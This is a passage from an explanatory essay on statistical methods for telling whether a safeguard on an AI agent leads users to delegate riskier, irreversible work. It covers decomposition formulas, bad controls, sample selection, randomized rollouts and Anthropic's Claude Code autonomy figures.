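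Melitz and Polanec compare newcomers with continuing firms in the same period. An older method compares everyone with the overall average in the first period, which can attribute a change to newcomers that they didn't cause. Suppose continuing users' rate rises from 1% to 2%, and newcomers, who make half of the later actions, also have a rate of 2%. The overall rate would have been 2% without the newcomers, but the older method attributes half of the rise to them.

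This made a large difference in Slovenian manufacturing, where output per worker rose by 50.3 points on a logarithmic scale between 1995 and 2000. The older method assigned 9.9 of those points to new firms, which were more productive than the 1995 average. Melitz and Polanec assigned them −2.3, because they were less productive than the surviving firms.

In version B, the newcomers' term is negative (−0.704) only because the continuing users' choices have become much riskier than the newcomers'. The newcomers behave exactly as the continuing users do in version A, so the negative term is not evidence that cautious newcomers made the product safer.

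Kitagawa's formula can also split the first term. In version A, none of the continuing users' change comes from their task mix. In version B, their new mix adds 0.08 × (19 − 0.45), or 1.484 points, and the lower rates subtract 0.214. A team that suspects risk compensation should look first at the 1.484 points, since they come from the same people handing over different work.

### When task choice is part of the effect

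Suppose version B is what happened, and a safeguard launched between the two months caused all of it. The agent became more careful with each kind of task, and people responded by giving it more email. The airbag equations of Winston, Maheshri and Mannering then apply almost unchanged, with the email share in place of driving speed:

total effect = −0.138 + 0.176 × 8 = +1.270

The first number is the safeguard's effect at the old task mix. Email grew by eight percentage points, and at the new rates each of those points adds 0.176 points to the irreversible share. Task choice is a mediator, like height in the plant example. The fixed-mix share includes only the −0.138 and leaves out the effect of the change in tasks. This is like measuring whether airbags would make drivers safer if they kept to their old speed. That is worth knowing, but Peltzman's question also covered changes in how people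 drove.

Economists call a variable that spoils an estimate in this way a bad control. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) quotes the usual rule from a 2009 textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. Good controls are variables we can think of as already fixed when the treatment was decided, while bad controls "might just as well be dependent variables too". By this rule, a user's job, subscription plan and connected tools on the day before the launch are good controls, but the tasks the user delegates after the launch are bad ones.

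Cinelli and colleagues point out that the rule isn't fully reliable. Adjusting for some variables from before the treatment can still mislead an analyst, as in Pearl's example with two hidden causes, and adjusting for some later ones does no harm. The rule is still a sensible first check for a usage log because it can be applied using dates alone.

Controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator itself, so leaving out the task labels isn't always enough. If email sessions are shorter than coding sessions, an analyst who adjusts for session length will remove some of the effect of the move to email. Adjusting for causes of task choice is safer. For example, adjusting for which tools people had connected before the launch won't hide their response to the safeguard, and it may make the estimate more precise.

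An analyst can't detect this mistake from the data alone. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, describes an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder and adjusts for it. The estimate is zero, with a narrow margin of error, although the true effect is 10. More data would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The analyst would need outside knowledge or a randomized experiment to discover the error.

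Someone might reply that a team can simply label the fixed-mix figure as the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through task choice. That is fair if the emails before and after the launch were alike, but they may not have been. Suppose people delegated only quick replies in the first month, and 20% of the actions on those were irreversible. After the launch they also hand over difficult messages, which need more drafts, so only 17.5% of the actions are irreversible. The continuing users' 10,000 email actions in version B could then be 2,000 on quick replies and 8,000 on difficult messages:

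(2,000 × 20% + 8,000 × 17.5%) / 10,000 = 18%

The email rate fell two points, although the rate for each kind of email stayed the same. An analyst who splits the log by task would wrongly credit the safeguard with the drop. A baseline for each user-and-task pair wouldn't prevent this error, because the same person is now delegating a different kind of email.

Cinelli and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that adjusting for a mediator biases even the estimated direct effect if something unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. In their real-world example, babies of women who smoked during pregnancy were more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reversed. A plausible reason is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, something else must have caused it, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which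 can be more dangerous than smoking.

### The safeguard may also decide who is in the log

The same reasoning applies to users, so in version A the safeguard may have led people to delegate riskier work even though no existing user became bolder. A company that would never have let an agent write to its customers might sign up because of the safeguard. User fixed effects leave such companies out completely.

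Comparisons of continuing users also leave out people who quit. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for variables the treatment can affect is "almost always a bad idea", and that choosing a sample can have the same effect as adjusting. Its example is a study of education's effect on wages that includes only people with jobs, when education also affects who has a job. Comparing only continuing users has the same weakness if the safeguard affects who continues. For instance, if the safeguard blocks harmless commands and some cautious users leave in annoyance, those who remain may respond to it differently from those who left.

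I expect this to matter less over one month than over a year. If the safeguard reaches some users before others, the team can check by comparing how many leave in each group.

### Why version B is still not proof

User fixed effects don't control for changes in people's circumstances, and several such changes could produce version B without any safeguard. The company may have released an email integration in the same week. Some of the 100 people may have moved from programming to customer support, or a product recall may have given everyone more customers to answer.

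Even if the safeguard did lead people to delegate more email, that doesn't mean they became careless. *Delegating or Doing?* suggests that people may handle risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often. For example, someone might delegate five times as much email but read every draft.

Small studies give some reason to take both versions seriously. The stable personal tendency described in *Delegating or Doing?* would favor version A, though it is only a hypothesis in that study. In *Assistant or Actor?*, the 20 students reported being highly willing to use the agent in future if it had safeguards, and 15 asked for better previews of its actions. If they acted on those answers, a safeguard could lead some people to delegate work they now do themselves, as in version B.

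To find out why continuing users changed, a team needs records that most task tables leave out:

| What to check | The safeguard changed people's choices | A new email tool | A change of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each person's email work grows | After they get the safeguard | After they connect the tool | After they change roles |
| People who had the same email tool throughout | Email grows | Email stays level | Email grows for those who changed roles |
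| Emails that people still write by hand | Fewer | Fewer | Often more |
| People who, by random choice, get the safeguard a month later | Email stays level until then | Email grows just as much | Email grows just as much |

Checking the third row requires records from outside the agent, such as a count of all the messages a support team sends. If the total stays the same while the agent sends more of them, people are delegating work they used to do themselves. If the total also grows, they may have more messages to answer.

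The last row is the strongest evidence because it holds even if the team has missed another explanation. The company would switch the safeguard on for a random half of its existing users, wait a month, and compare everyone in the two halves, including people who quit. If email grew to 10% of actions in both halves, the safeguard didn't cause the growth. The test wouldn't cover customers who signed up because of the safeguard, so the company would have to ask new customers why they signed up or compare regions where the safeguard launched at different times.

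Real usage logs often don't show which activity came from the same user. Anthropic can follow individual users in Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, but not on its public API, where the mix of work is much wider.

Even a log from one organization can fit both explanations. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that users are granting Claude more autonomy. That may well be right, but the intervention figure is an average over sessions, so it would also fall if new employees intervened less or if work shifted toward easier tasks. A better model also gives the same person fewer reasons to step in.

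### Choosing between the three measures

The raw share measures how much of the agent's current work nobody can undo. It needs no assumptions about causes and includes every way a safeguard might change the total, whether through existing users, new customers or the agent itself. A team that wants to estimate harm should start with this share and report the counts as well. In both versions, irreversible actions rose from 890 to 2,912. If the same fraction of them went wrong as before, lasting mistakes would have more than tripled, and a safeguard would have to prevent about 69% of those mistakes to keep their number level. The raw figures can't show what caused the rise, though, and a company that doubles its customers will see the count grow even if nothing else changes.

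The fixed-mix share is better for judging the agent. An engineer who has changed how it handles email wants to know whether the same work now involves fewer irreversible actions, regardless of how many support teams signed up that month. The fall from 0.89% to 0.75% is useful evidence that it does, provided the emails themselves are similar. The fall is poor evidence against risk compensation, because the fixed-mix share would drop by the same amount whether continuing users kept their old habits or quintupled their email work.

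To assess risk compensation among existing users, the team should first report the within-user change without adjusting for task, because it is the only one of the three figures that distinguishes version A from version B. The team can then split that change into task choice and lower rates, and use dates, tool connections or a delayed rollout to look for the cause. It should report the terms for new and departing users alongside the within-user change, since a safeguard can change who uses the agent as well as what they use it for.
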